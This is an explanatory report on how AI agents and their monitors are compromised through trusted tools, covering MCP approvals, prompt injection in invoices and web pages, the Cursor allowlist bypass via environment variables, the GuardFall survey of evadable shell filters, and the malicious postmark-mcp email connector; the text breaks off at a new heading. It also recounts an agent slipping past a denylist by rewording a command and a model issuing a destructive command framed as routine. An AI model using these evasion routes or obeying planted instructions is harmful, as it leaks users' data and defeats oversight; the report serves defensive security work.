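# Trusted Tools as a Route to Compromising AI Agents and Their Monitors

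## How agents come to trust their tools

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool is any program or service that the agent can call, from a shell command to an email service. Without tools, a model can only give advice, and the user has to carry out the steps. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this arrangement as the model's hands. Tools let the model act, but they also bring in code from outside suppliers, which often runs with access to the user's files and accounts.

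Somebody has to approve each tool, and they usually do so only once. That approval stays in force for later uses and often for later versions of the same tool. An attacker can exploit this standing trust without defeating the model. The scanners and loggers that organisations install to watch their agents are approved tools too, so an attacker can exploit trust in them in the same way.

### One task from request to result

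A bookkeeper at a small company might ask an AI agent every Friday to read the week's invoices and email a summary to the finance manager. The agent's model works inside a scaffold, the software that runs its tool calls, keeps its context and applies its permissions.

| Step | What happens | Who checks permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The bookkeeper signs in and asks for the summary. | The scaffold checks who is asking and whether that person may use the agent. |
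| 2. Tool list | The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of tools, here an invoice reader and an email sender. | The administrator's settings determine which tools appear. |
| 3. Tool call | The model produces a structured request to read the invoice folder. | The scaffold looks for the tool on its allowlist. If the tool is missing, the scaffold asks the bookkeeper or a second model. |
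| 4. Execution | The invoice reader opens the folder with a stored credential. | The storage service checks whether the credential covers that folder. |
| 5. Result | The scaffold adds the text of the invoices to what the model reads next. | Usually nobody. Some scaffolds scan the text for planted instructions. |
| 6. Email | The model writes the summary and calls the email sender. | The scaffold repeats the check from step 3, and the mail service checks the credential. |
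| 7. Report | The email sender returns a success message, and the model tells the bookkeeper that the summary has gone. | Nobody. |

An allowlist is a list of commands, tools or network addresses that the scaffold permits without asking again. A tool call is only text, with no effect outside the model and its scaffold, until the scaffold runs it in step 4, so step 3 is the natural place to stop a bad action.

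The email sender in this example is a connector, a program that links an agent to an outside service. Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP, the application that the user runs is the host, the part of it that handles the protocol is the client, and the connector is a server. The client requests a list of the server's tools and receives their names, descriptions and expected inputs. To use a tool, the client sends its name and arguments, and the server returns a result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

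The Model Context Protocol leaves most of the checking to whoever builds the host. The specification's section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, reports that many implementations have no authentication. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, conclude from the research they surveyed that human approval at the host is the main defence against harmful agent actions and often the only one.

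The checks in the table establish different things, even when all of them work. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action for this person and this task. In step 6, the mail service can confirm that the connector's credential is valid, but it cannot check whether the bookkeeper wanted this message to go to this address. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for deciding permission afresh at every tool call, although in practice people mostly grant it once for many calls. Their proposal applies the old security principle that a system should check each access at the moment of use.

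### Why people stop checking

Repeated approval is slow, and the prompts tend to arrive while the user is busy with something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how users respond. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, though most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can evidently say no when a question looks worth reading.

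Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they had been hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

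The results warrant some caution because Anthropic published them in the announcement that made this automated check its default, and because the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command would have had no consequences for them. An engineer guarding a live database may well read more carefully. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, although paid testers might also tire faster than people with something at stake.

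Many users have responded to the prompts by turning them off. By Anthropic's count, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constantly clicking through prompts. But he notes that the automated check let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he worries more about attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads.

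People understandably click "always allow" under these conditions, because a prompt they approve without reading takes up their time and protects very little. But the click usually covers less than they suppose.

### What an approval covers

An approval may cover a tool's name, a version of its code, the arguments it receives, and the data it returns. Suppose on the third Friday the bookkeeper clicks "always allow" for the email sender, which the scaffold lists as `send_email`. A simple scaffold stores only that name.

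A tool's name is weak evidence of its identity. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `send_email`, and the servers themselves may share a name. Some hosts have looked up tool names across public registries and local files, and the NSA reports that attackers could exploit name collisions there to get their own code loaded. The remedy is to record each tool's source along with its name.

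The version is the part that people most often forget. When the company that makes the connector releases new code, `send_email` stays on the scaffold's allowlist. An MCP server should send a notification when its list of tools changes, but new code behind an unchanged name and description doesn't change that list. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without anyone's approval, and that users frequently never learn of it. It cites a demonstration in which researchers built a server that showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

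Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, so later changes do not arrive automatically. It works well for software the company runs itself. If the connector runs on the supplier's machines, the company has no copy to pin and must rely on the supplier to announce changes.

Clicking "always allow" for `send_email` approves every later call to the tool, whatever its arguments. These are the recipient, the subject, the text and any attachments, and they determine whether a message is a routine summary or a leak of the company's accounts. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent accidental leaks, but a standing approval removes the prompt in which the user would have seen them. The risk is greater with more powerful tools. If a tool runs scripts, its argument is itself a program, so approving the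 tool by name amounts to approving nearly anything. Anthropic found that a large share of the standing rules in Claude Code were of this kind.

The data a tool returns may be false or may contain instructions. The email sender's success message doesn't prove that the email was sent, and a host that validates the format of a result will still accept a false result in the correct format. The bookkeeper approved the invoice reader, but suppliers wrote the invoices it reads, and one of them could include a line telling the agent to send the summary to another address as well.

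Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem persists by comparing it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection for good because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model enforces no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by marking outside text as data and training models to give it less weight. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated SQL injection, and advises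 designers to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

### Confused deputies and altered tools

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, which its former employee Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had special permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler, which had permission to write there, overwrote the records.

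In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. None of the code was faulty in the ordinary sense. A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads to use its authority on their behalf. The invoice agent fits this description closely. It can send mail from the company's account because the bookkeeper is allowed to, and a supplier with no access to that account can get it to send a message by writing the right sentence in an invoice. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy because the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the human at the top of the chain.

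An altered tool causes a different kind of failure. Suppose nobody has tampered with the invoices, and the model correctly asks for one email to the finance manager, but the connector's latest release also keeps a copy for someone else. The deputy's own code is hostile, which makes this a Trojan horse, the companion problem Hardy mentions. It often comes about through a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a supplier they already trust.

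After a prompt injection, the tool call usually looks wrong because it contains an address that the bookkeeper never mentioned. With an altered connector, the call looks correct, and the harm happens afterward. Tying each use of authority to the person who asked for it helps against a confused deputy. The defenses against an altered tool are pinning, checking where the code came from, and limiting what the tool can reach even if it is compromised.

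Real attacks can combine more than one type. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow (an altered tool), then uses crafted requests to have the agent change contracts and approve payments (a confused deputy). No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed each action.

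### What a monitor can and cannot see

A monitor is a person, program or model that scans, logs, reviews or blocks what an agent does. Examples include the bookkeeper reading a permission prompt, a scanner that inspects new packages, and a model gateway, which is a service an organisation uses to route, log and control its calls to AI models.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide which calls to block. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for approval, and the tools' results so that planted text cannot reach the classifier directly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what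 its user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

If this monitor watched the invoice agent, it would see a call to `send_email` with a strange recipient and might well block it. If the connector itself made the copy, the monitor would not see it. And if the bookkeeper has already put `send_email` on the allowlist, a scaffold of this design runs the call without consulting the classifier. Anthropic suspends the broadest allowlist rules while the classifier is in use, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass it, but narrower rules stay in force.

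Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states a general theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often attacks stay confined to one layer, and many will leave traces in several. It is still a reason to place monitors at more than one layer.

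A monitor also depends on software and credentials that an attacker can get at. People have to install and update the software, and it can have flaws. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test connectors, that let attackers run their own code through it until version 0.14.1 fixed it. Because a monitor must read whatever it inspects, it also needs credentials, sometimes broader ones than the agent has. A model gateway, for example, holds the keys to an organisation's model accounts.

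Monitoring also needs truthful inputs. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that tools may act outside the monitored part of a system, and gives the hypothetical example of an update agent with broad write access that deletes the firewall logs because someone asked it to tidy up. It recommends denying agents write access to logs and running several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system records. For the invoice agent, that would mean comparing the connector's success message with the mail server's record of what was sent and to whom.

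### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to any incident in which a trusted tool fails.

- **Who granted the trust?** It may have been a user clicking through a prompt, an administrator, or a vendor whose default settings nobody changed.
- **What changed afterwards?** The tool may have a new owner or new code. Sometimes the tool stayed the same and an attacker supplied the arguments or the data.
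- **Who noticed?** An organisation whose own monitor raised the alarm is in a better position than one that heard from an outside researcher.
- **How long did it take?** The delay between the change and its discovery bounds how many messages, keys or files an attacker could have collected.
- **What was the fix?** Withdrawing a bad release stops that release. The next one will arrive through the same standing approval unless somebody also changes what the approval covers.

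## Approved shell commands in coding agents

Programming agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that reads text commands and starts other programs. This lets them build, test and install software, but also delete files and read login keys, because the shell usually runs with all the permissions of the user's account. Most products therefore check commands before they reach the shell, and many let users keep an allowlist of approved commands to reduce interruptions.

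### An altered environment in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor built for programming with AI. By default, its agent asks before running any shell command, but users can switch to a mode in which commands on an allowlist run without approval. Every other command should still require approval, so a user who leaves the list empty should be asked every time.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that some commands ran without approval. Cursor's servers judged a command partly by whether it started a separate program, so they let through commands built into the shell even when the allowlist was empty. Several of these built-in commands can change environment variables, which are named settings that other programs read when they start, such as the user's language or the folder for temporary files.

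A normally harmless command can then do harm because its effect depends on those settings. The bookkeeper from the earlier example might approve an instruction to pay the usual supplier, which is safe until someone edits the record of who that is. In Cursor, the attack began with a prompt injection in a web page or document. The agent followed the injected text and changed the settings without triggering an approval prompt. When the user or the allowlist later approved an ordinary development command, the altered settings caused it to run the attacker's code. In Lisichkin's demonstration, the attack stole the user's private login keys. Some variants needed no approval at any point.

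Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, notes that the approval prompt in this attack was accurate, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

In 2020, the security firm Elttam published research on running code through environment variables. An attacker then needed access to the machine first, and anyone with that access had simpler options. An attacker no longer needs prior access if an agent on the machine acts on text from strangers.

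Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the flaw on August 11, 2025. Cursor acknowledged a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 2.3 as affected and gives a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 (high). MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the underlying record, cites Cursor's advisory and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no exploitation on the day of publication.

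Cursor now asks the user to approve any command that its parser cannot classify. This blocks the methods Lisichkin demonstrated, but he thinks people who rely on predictable allowlists are still at risk.

Cursor had already repaired the same feature at least twice. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) documents an allowlist bypass that Cursor fixed in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) covers another, which took the company more than three months to fix. Cursor also used to offer a denylist, a list of forbidden commands. In *The Denylist Delusion*, Naamneh and Gold (2025) found four ways around it, and Cursor told them it would retire the denylist. The researchers advised users to switch to the allowlist in the meantime.

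### Why the filter and the shell disagree

A filter of this kind checks a command's text before the shell receives it. The shell then replaces some parts of that text, discards others, and runs the result. Two lines that differ when the filter checks them may therefore run as the same command. Naamneh and Gold state as a theorem that, for every command on a denylist, infinitely many commands that are not on the list behave identically, so making the list longer doesn't help.

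An allowlist is better in principle, because an unfamiliar command prompts the user for approval instead of running. But the filter can still misidentify the program a line will start, and approving a program by name leaves its arguments unchecked. The Cursor case shows that a filter could also interpret a line correctly but misjudge its effect, because an earlier line had changed the settings.

### The GuardFall survey

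In *GuardFall*, Ben Simon (2026) measured how common the mismatch is. His company, Adversa AI, had found a way past the command filter in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. It then examined ten more open-source agents, choosing the most popular ones for coding and computer use as of May 2026, judged by community activity and GitHub stars. All of them could run shell commands by default.

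For each agent, the researchers read the source code to find the check, if there was one, and tested disguised commands directly against it. They used five general kinds of disguise, with 13 to 23 cases per agent depending on which kinds applied. They also ran the agents themselves on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and planted instructions in material such as project files and connector output. A marker file showed whether a harmful command had taken effect.

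| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter compares the command's text with known patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | The filters missed nearly everything, including 16 of 16 cases in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose. |
| Filter first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | The filters missed 2 of 13 cases in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo Code. |
| No filter; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Harmful commands ran once automatic approval was on. |
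| Commands run in a container, a disposable isolated environment | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The container protected the user's machine until the researchers switched it off. |
| Filter interprets the command much as the shell would | Continue | None of 21 disguised commands ran without permission. |

Continue passed because its filter parses a command as the shell would before checking it. The filter also evaluates any command nested inside another, prompts the user about parts whose value it cannot determine in advance, and blocks a short list of destructive commands. Ben Simon acknowledges that some forms of two kinds of disguise can still get through.

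The result of ten failures and one pass depends on which settings count. OpenHands and SWE-agent failed only after the researchers turned off their default protection. Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands in its default editor mode, but its command-line version has a comparable switch, an automatic mode. With that mode on, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and the other six were on the list that Continue always refuses. Ben Simon defends the ranking by arguing that most developers run agents directly on their own machines, with real files and credentials in reach, and that people often switch containers off there. That seems a fair reason to prefer Continue's filter to the other filters, but it is weaker evidence that Continue is safer than an agent whose container stays on.

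An attack also needed the model to produce the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a destructive command when asked for it directly, but produced the same command when the request looked like a routine project task. The command then reached the user's machine without a human decision only if automatic approval was on or the container was off. Neither condition is rare, because automated build systems have nobody to answer an approval prompt. In at least one agent, a settings file in a downloaded project could turn on automatic execution without the user choosing it, so Ben Simon recommends treating such files as untrusted code.

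The live tests used one model on one type of computer, and the survey excluded closed products such as Cursor and Claude Code. A different model might refuse more often, but the filters' failures don't depend on the model, since the researchers also tested the filters directly.

### The cost of each remedy

The most direct fix is for the filter to interpret commands as the shell would. Ben Simon estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce Continue's design in two days. The design requires users to answer confirmation prompts, because many harmless commands contain parts that the filter cannot evaluate in advance. A developer using Continue confirms several such commands in a session, and Ben Simon attributes the automatic mode, in which most of the protection did not apply, to these interruptions.

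Better interpretation of commands also has limits. Hermes now undoes simple disguises before matching a command against its rules, but Nous Research warns in *Security* that those rules are not a complete shell interpreter and cannot account for every script, renamed program or variable. Environment variables have continued to cause problems in other tools. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48721* describes how the permission check in Warp, another programming tool, mishandled them until a fix in May 2026. In September, HiddenLayer reported a similar weakness in Mistral Vibe.

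In version 2.3, Cursor chose to ask a person when the meaning is unclear. This requires less engineering than a full interpreter and errs on the safe side, provided the person can tell what the command will do. In the original attack, the user could not have told from the approved command alone, so the prompt has to come earlier, when the settings change. Anthropic's experiment suggested that frequent prompts also wear people down. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *[Feature] Whitelist for automatically run terminal commands*, one user called manual confirmation a "productivity killer".

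When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve its commands. Hermes blocks flagged commands in scheduled jobs by default, which is safe but may leave the job unfinished. Many teams instead approve everything in advance. A second model can also review commands in the user's place, and Cursor's reviewing model can open a script before deciding whether to let a command run it. Cursor concedes in *Run Modes* that this reviewer may allow or block a call when the user would have done the opposite.

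Lisichkin argues that vendors should retire allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Hermes already skips its dangerous-command checks when it runs in a container, since the container is supposed to limit the damage.

Docker applies this reasoning to the Cursor attack in an explanation of its own product that includes the product's weak points. In Docker's sandbox, the planted text would still work and the attacker's code would still run, but the file containing the user's login key would not be there to copy. The code could still use the key while the sandbox was running, because Docker gives programs inside it a way to log in to other services. The project folder is also shared with the user's machine by default, so a file altered inside the sandbox could cause harm outside it.

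Isolation is also inconvenient. Commands that need full network access or must write outside the project can't run in Cursor's sandbox. A user in *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025) complained that simple commands failed there. Each exception made to get work done gives the agent access to something valuable. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson worries about a well-restricted container that still has access to a company's test database.

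Isolating the agent in a sandbox is the strongest of these remedies against a deliberate attacker, because the protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the command. A filter inside the sandbox is still useful for catching ordinary mistakes, especially when the agent is working on important files.

### Is an allowlist a security boundary?

When HiddenLayer reported its bypass in 2025, Cursor replied that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that a vendor commits to defending against deliberate attack, so any bypass is a security flaw. According to Cursor, the allowlist only saves users from answering the same approval prompt repeatedly, and anyone who needs protection should use the sandbox.

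Other vendors take a similar view. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* describes the company's command rules as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent" and recommends isolation against a hostile one. The opencode security policy, quoted in *Does opencode support sandboxing?*, describes permission prompts as a feature meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing. The project doesn't accept vulnerability reports about bypassing them.

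The vendors are right on the technical point, as their own repair histories and GuardFall both suggest. Before Lisichkin published, Cursor had also warned users in the October 2025 version of *Agent Security* that it did not consider the allowlist "a security control" and that bypasses might be possible. But researchers had been reporting bypasses to the company for months by then, so the page doesn't show what users read when they first turned the feature on.

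The rest of Cursor's documentation is less consistent. *LLM Safety and Controls*, Cursor's guide for companies, lists restrictions on terminal commands among the "hard boundaries" that work regardless of what the model suggests. Further down the same page, Cursor says the allowlist is not a security boundary and advises combining it with hooks, small programs that inspect an action before it happens. Cursor's sample hook for blocking a command searches the command's text for a program's name, the approach that did worst in GuardFall. Nous Research likewise says its security guide covers "every security boundary", starting with command approval.

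Some users expected the lists to limit what the agent could run. In *Dangerous change in last update!*, a Cursor user found that the agent had run a command missing from the allowlist, because a new version ran it in the sandbox instead. The user described the expected behaviour as "Obey allow-list!" In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, another user reported that the agent had started a forbidden program by wording the command differently, with no attacker involved. This is a single report, but such rules should at least restrain an agent that makes honest mistakes. HiddenLayer's researchers called the setting that follows the allowlist "secure" while reporting a way around it.

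The vulnerability records also count against the vendors' reply. Cursor published an advisory for the 2026 flaw and fixed it, and NVD's *CVE-2026-9367 Detail* treats a weakness in Hermes's command filter as a vulnerability too. Defects in a convenience feature would also deserve fixing, but the severity of the Cursor flaw comes from what the user could lose, and the user was exposed to that loss because the allowlist had replaced a human check.

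Allowlists can be labeled more clearly. Anthropic lists allowlisting in Claude Code under "prompt fatigue mitigation" and warns that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Cursor made its Auto-review mode the recommended default in May 2026. This mode runs shell commands in a sandbox when it can and sends other calls to a model for review. Calls on the user's allowlist still run immediately, and Cursor describes the calls that skip review as "known-safe".

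## An email connector that began copying messages: postmark-mcp

In the Cursor attack, an approved command became harmful because an attacker had changed the settings around it. In September 2025, a developer changed an approved tool itself. The tool, postmark-mcp, was a connector that let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

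### Ten days on npm

Postmark had written a connector called postmark-mcp and put its code on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had not published the connector on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, so the name was free there. On September 15, 2025, an outside developer uploaded a copy to npm under the same name. The copy still credited the original's author, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies as a Postmark employee. The uploader also looked credible. Koi found that he was a software engineer who used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects, and The Hacker News (2025) counted 31 other packages on his npm account.

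The first fifteen versions worked as described, and Koi reports that developers recommended the package to their teams. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, contained one new line, which added an outside address to outgoing emails as a blind copy (BCC), hidden from the other recipients. The last version, 1.0.18, came out the same day and kept that line.

Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in behaviour, and its researchers then found the line. Koi says the scanner caught the change as soon as it appeared, but the company published its report on September 25, eight days after the release. The developer did not answer when Koi contacted him, and he deleted the package from npm. Installed copies kept working and copying messages until somebody uninstalled them. A day later, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious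 from version 1.0.16.

Postmark said that it had not developed or authorised the package and that its own service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The shared name had caused confusion. Snyk, a security company, wrote in *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* that it could not tell whether Postmark's own GitHub project was involved, partly because that project had gone offline about an hour earlier.

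Koi wonders whether an honest developer had money troubles or received a tempting offer. Postmark describes an impostor who built trust in order to abuse it. The dates fit Postmark's version better, since the harmless phase lasted about two days. Koi also warns of tools that stay harmless for months before they become malicious, which is possible, but postmark-mcp is not an example.

### Why nobody saw anything wrong

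If the bookkeeper's agent had used this connector to send the Friday summary, the model would have supplied the finance manager's address, a subject and the text. In the code that Snyk published, the connector adds the outside address as a blind copy after it receives the call, so even a prompt that displayed every input would have shown the bookkeeper a correct email. The finance manager would have received the email, and the connector would have reported success with the right recipient and subject.

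A monitor watching the agent's tool calls would have seen the same thing. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a monitor that sits between the client and its connectors and looks for suspicious sequences of calls. The design has not yet been implemented, and it addresses attacks in which several innocent-looking calls add up to a theft. Here the agent made a single call, which was what the user wanted.

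The evidence was in Postmark's records, because its servers received each request with the extra address in it. That is why Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to check their email logs. The copies also increased the number of emails counted against a customer's plan. According to Postmark's *How does Monthly Pricing work?*, each blind-copied address counts as one more email, so an affected message to one person counted as two. Few customers would have noticed the increase. A company whose agent sent 50 emails a day would have gone from about 1,500 a month to 3,000, and the smallest paid plan covers 10,000 for a flat $15. A developer on the free plan was more likely to notice, because its limit of 100 emails a month would have run out after 50 messages.

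### Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi offered its estimate openly as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that about 20% of them were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

- 1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations
- 300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day
- 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

The number of downloads is the only measured figure, and it is a weak indicator of how many users the package had. The count includes downloads by automated build systems, security scanners and mirrors (services that copy the whole registry), as well as repeat downloads by the same person, so it can overstate the number of users. It can also be too low, because a company can download a package once and copy it to a hundred machines.

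Automated downloads may have made up a large share of postmark-mcp's total. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, so Koi's figure of "1,500 times every single week" can describe only about one week. The developer published about 18 versions within three days, and a service that copies every new release would have downloaded each of them. Thirty such services would account for 540 downloads, about a third of the total. Some of the remaining downloads were of the harmless versions.

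No data supports the other two assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each. If 2% of the downloads were in active use, the range would fall to 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Many people who install a ten-day-old connector are presumably trying it out and may send only a few test messages.

Koi's claim that the connector copied every email is also slightly too broad. In the code of version 1.0.18, the tool for ordinary emails added the hidden address, but the tool for emails based on a stored template did not. Messages that a company's website sent straight to Postmark never passed through the connector.

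The figures became less accurate as they spread. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Koi had assumed 20% of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000 organisations, but the magazine gave the total as 300 in the same sentence. The number of victims remains unknown, but anyone who sent emails through version 1.0.16 or later gave a stranger the full text and attachments.

### What MCP requires when a tool changes

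The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated July 28, 2026, allows a server to change its list of tools over time, but not to vary the list between connections or as a side effect of other requests. This appears to prohibit the trick in the demonstration that the NSA cited, where a tool's description turned malicious after its second use, but a malicious server can break the rule.

When its list changes, a server should send a notice, which goes only to clients that have subscribed. The notice does not describe the change, so the client has to request the list again. The specification does not require the client to compare the new descriptions with the old ones, tell the user about a difference or ask for approval again. Narayan and colleagues also conclude that clients have no built-in way to detect a definition that changes after approval.

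Change notices are mainly a convenience for keeping the tool list up to date. In *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Cursor's command-line agent ignored the notices, so new tools didn't appear until the next restart.

None of these rules covers the code behind a tool.

| What changes after approval | What the client sees | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's description or inputs | Different text in the next tool list | The client compares the new text with the text the user approved. |
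| Code in a package on the user's machine | The same tool list | The user pins the version and compares releases before updating. |
| Code on the supplier's servers | The same tool list | The user has no code to compare and must check the tool's effects elsewhere. |

The postmark-mcp code changed on the user's machine. Snyk found only one notable difference between the last harmless version and 1.0.18: the added address. That addition didn't change the tool list, so even a server that followed every rule in the specification would have had no notice to send. The version number the connector gave clients didn't reveal the change either, because release 1.0.18 still reported itself as 1.0.0.

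MCP servers can also label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March blog post about the labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged that most clients trust a server once a user installs it. Such clients would have trusted postmark-mcp. Even accurate labels would not have changed with version 1.0.16, because the tool already sent email to outsiders.

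A proposed addition to MCP would have servers publish a digest for every tool, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying data changes. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a team whose software intercepts MCP traffic, listed the proposal as still open on May 1, and the July specification has no digest field in its tool definitions. Because postmark-mcp's code changed while its description stayed the same, a digest would have had to cover the code to reveal the change. Someone other than the server would also have to compute it, since a dishonest server could keep publishing the old one.

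### Which fixes would have helped

This was a case of impersonation, so the most direct remedy is to verify who publishes a connector. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes an official directory that opened in preview a week before the false package appeared. The directory ties each connector's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved it controls. An outsider could not have listed a connector under Postmark's domain, but he could have listed one called postmark-mcp under his own account, and users would have had to notice whose account it was. The directory also does not stop anyone from installing a package directly from npm.

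A verified name also doesn't show that the code is safe, and the directory leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces. If Postmark had shipped a bad release, or an attacker had taken over its account, the name would still have passed verification. Marketplaces for agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions, have the same problem with later versions.

Pinning would have protected anyone who had fixed the connector at version 1.0.15 or earlier, but those versions were the newest for only about two days. For the next eight days, a new user who pinned the latest release would have pinned the malicious code. A waiting period would have worked better. A company that refused any release less than two weeks old would never have installed postmark-mcp, and the delay would have done it little harm, because Koi's scanner did not need victims to find the problem.

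Somebody also has to decide when to update a pinned package. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi advises users to confirm that a connector comes from the official source, read its code and check the changes in every update. The change in 1.0.16 would have been easy to spot, since a comparison with the previous version shows a single new line containing a stranger's email address. But few people will read every release when a package has about 18 in three days, so most of the comparison has to be automated.

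Reviewers also had some warning signs before they read any code. *postmark-mcp*, a record of the package by the security company ReversingLabs, lists a single contributor, a recent publication date and no declared source repository. Many legitimate new packages share these traits, so they justify little more than a closer look. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions would have found nothing. Snyk recommends its own MCP scanner in its article on the case but concedes that this attack was in the code and used no planted instructions.

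Most forms of the usual advice about limiting a program's network access would have failed. The connector contacted Postmark, as it was supposed to, and Postmark's servers delivered the copy to the outsider. Snyk told victims to block the outsider's domain, but the connector never contacted that domain. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing connections, but the filter would have had to read the contents of the request, not just check its destination. A sandbox that permits connections to Postmark would also have let the request through.

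The email provider can check the recipients because it sees the complete message. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers of its email service restrict the addresses a given user may send to, including blind copies. According to Postmark's *How does the account approval process work?*, a new account can send only to the customer's own verified domains until Postmark's staff approve it. An unapproved account therefore could not have delivered the hidden copies.

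For the bookkeeper's agent, such a restriction would be easy to set up and effective. The agent writes to one finance manager, so its credential needs permission to send only to that address. The provider would then refuse any request that included a second address, and the company would know from the missing summary that something was wrong. This works even for someone whose first installed version was the malicious one, and it doesn't require anyone to read code.

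A fixed list of allowed recipients works less well for an agent that answers customers, because nobody can list the recipients in advance. The company could still forbid blind copies from that agent's credential where the email provider allows it, or compare the provider's records with the agent's tool calls. Either control has to run outside the connector.

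## Agent skills and plugins that changed after review

One new line of code made the postmark-mcp connector harmful, and anyone comparing two releases could have found it. A skill is mainly a set of instructions, so it can become harmful even if it contains no code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in only about 10% of 67,453 skills from one public registry. The rest consisted of written directions and reference material.

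### Instructions in place of code

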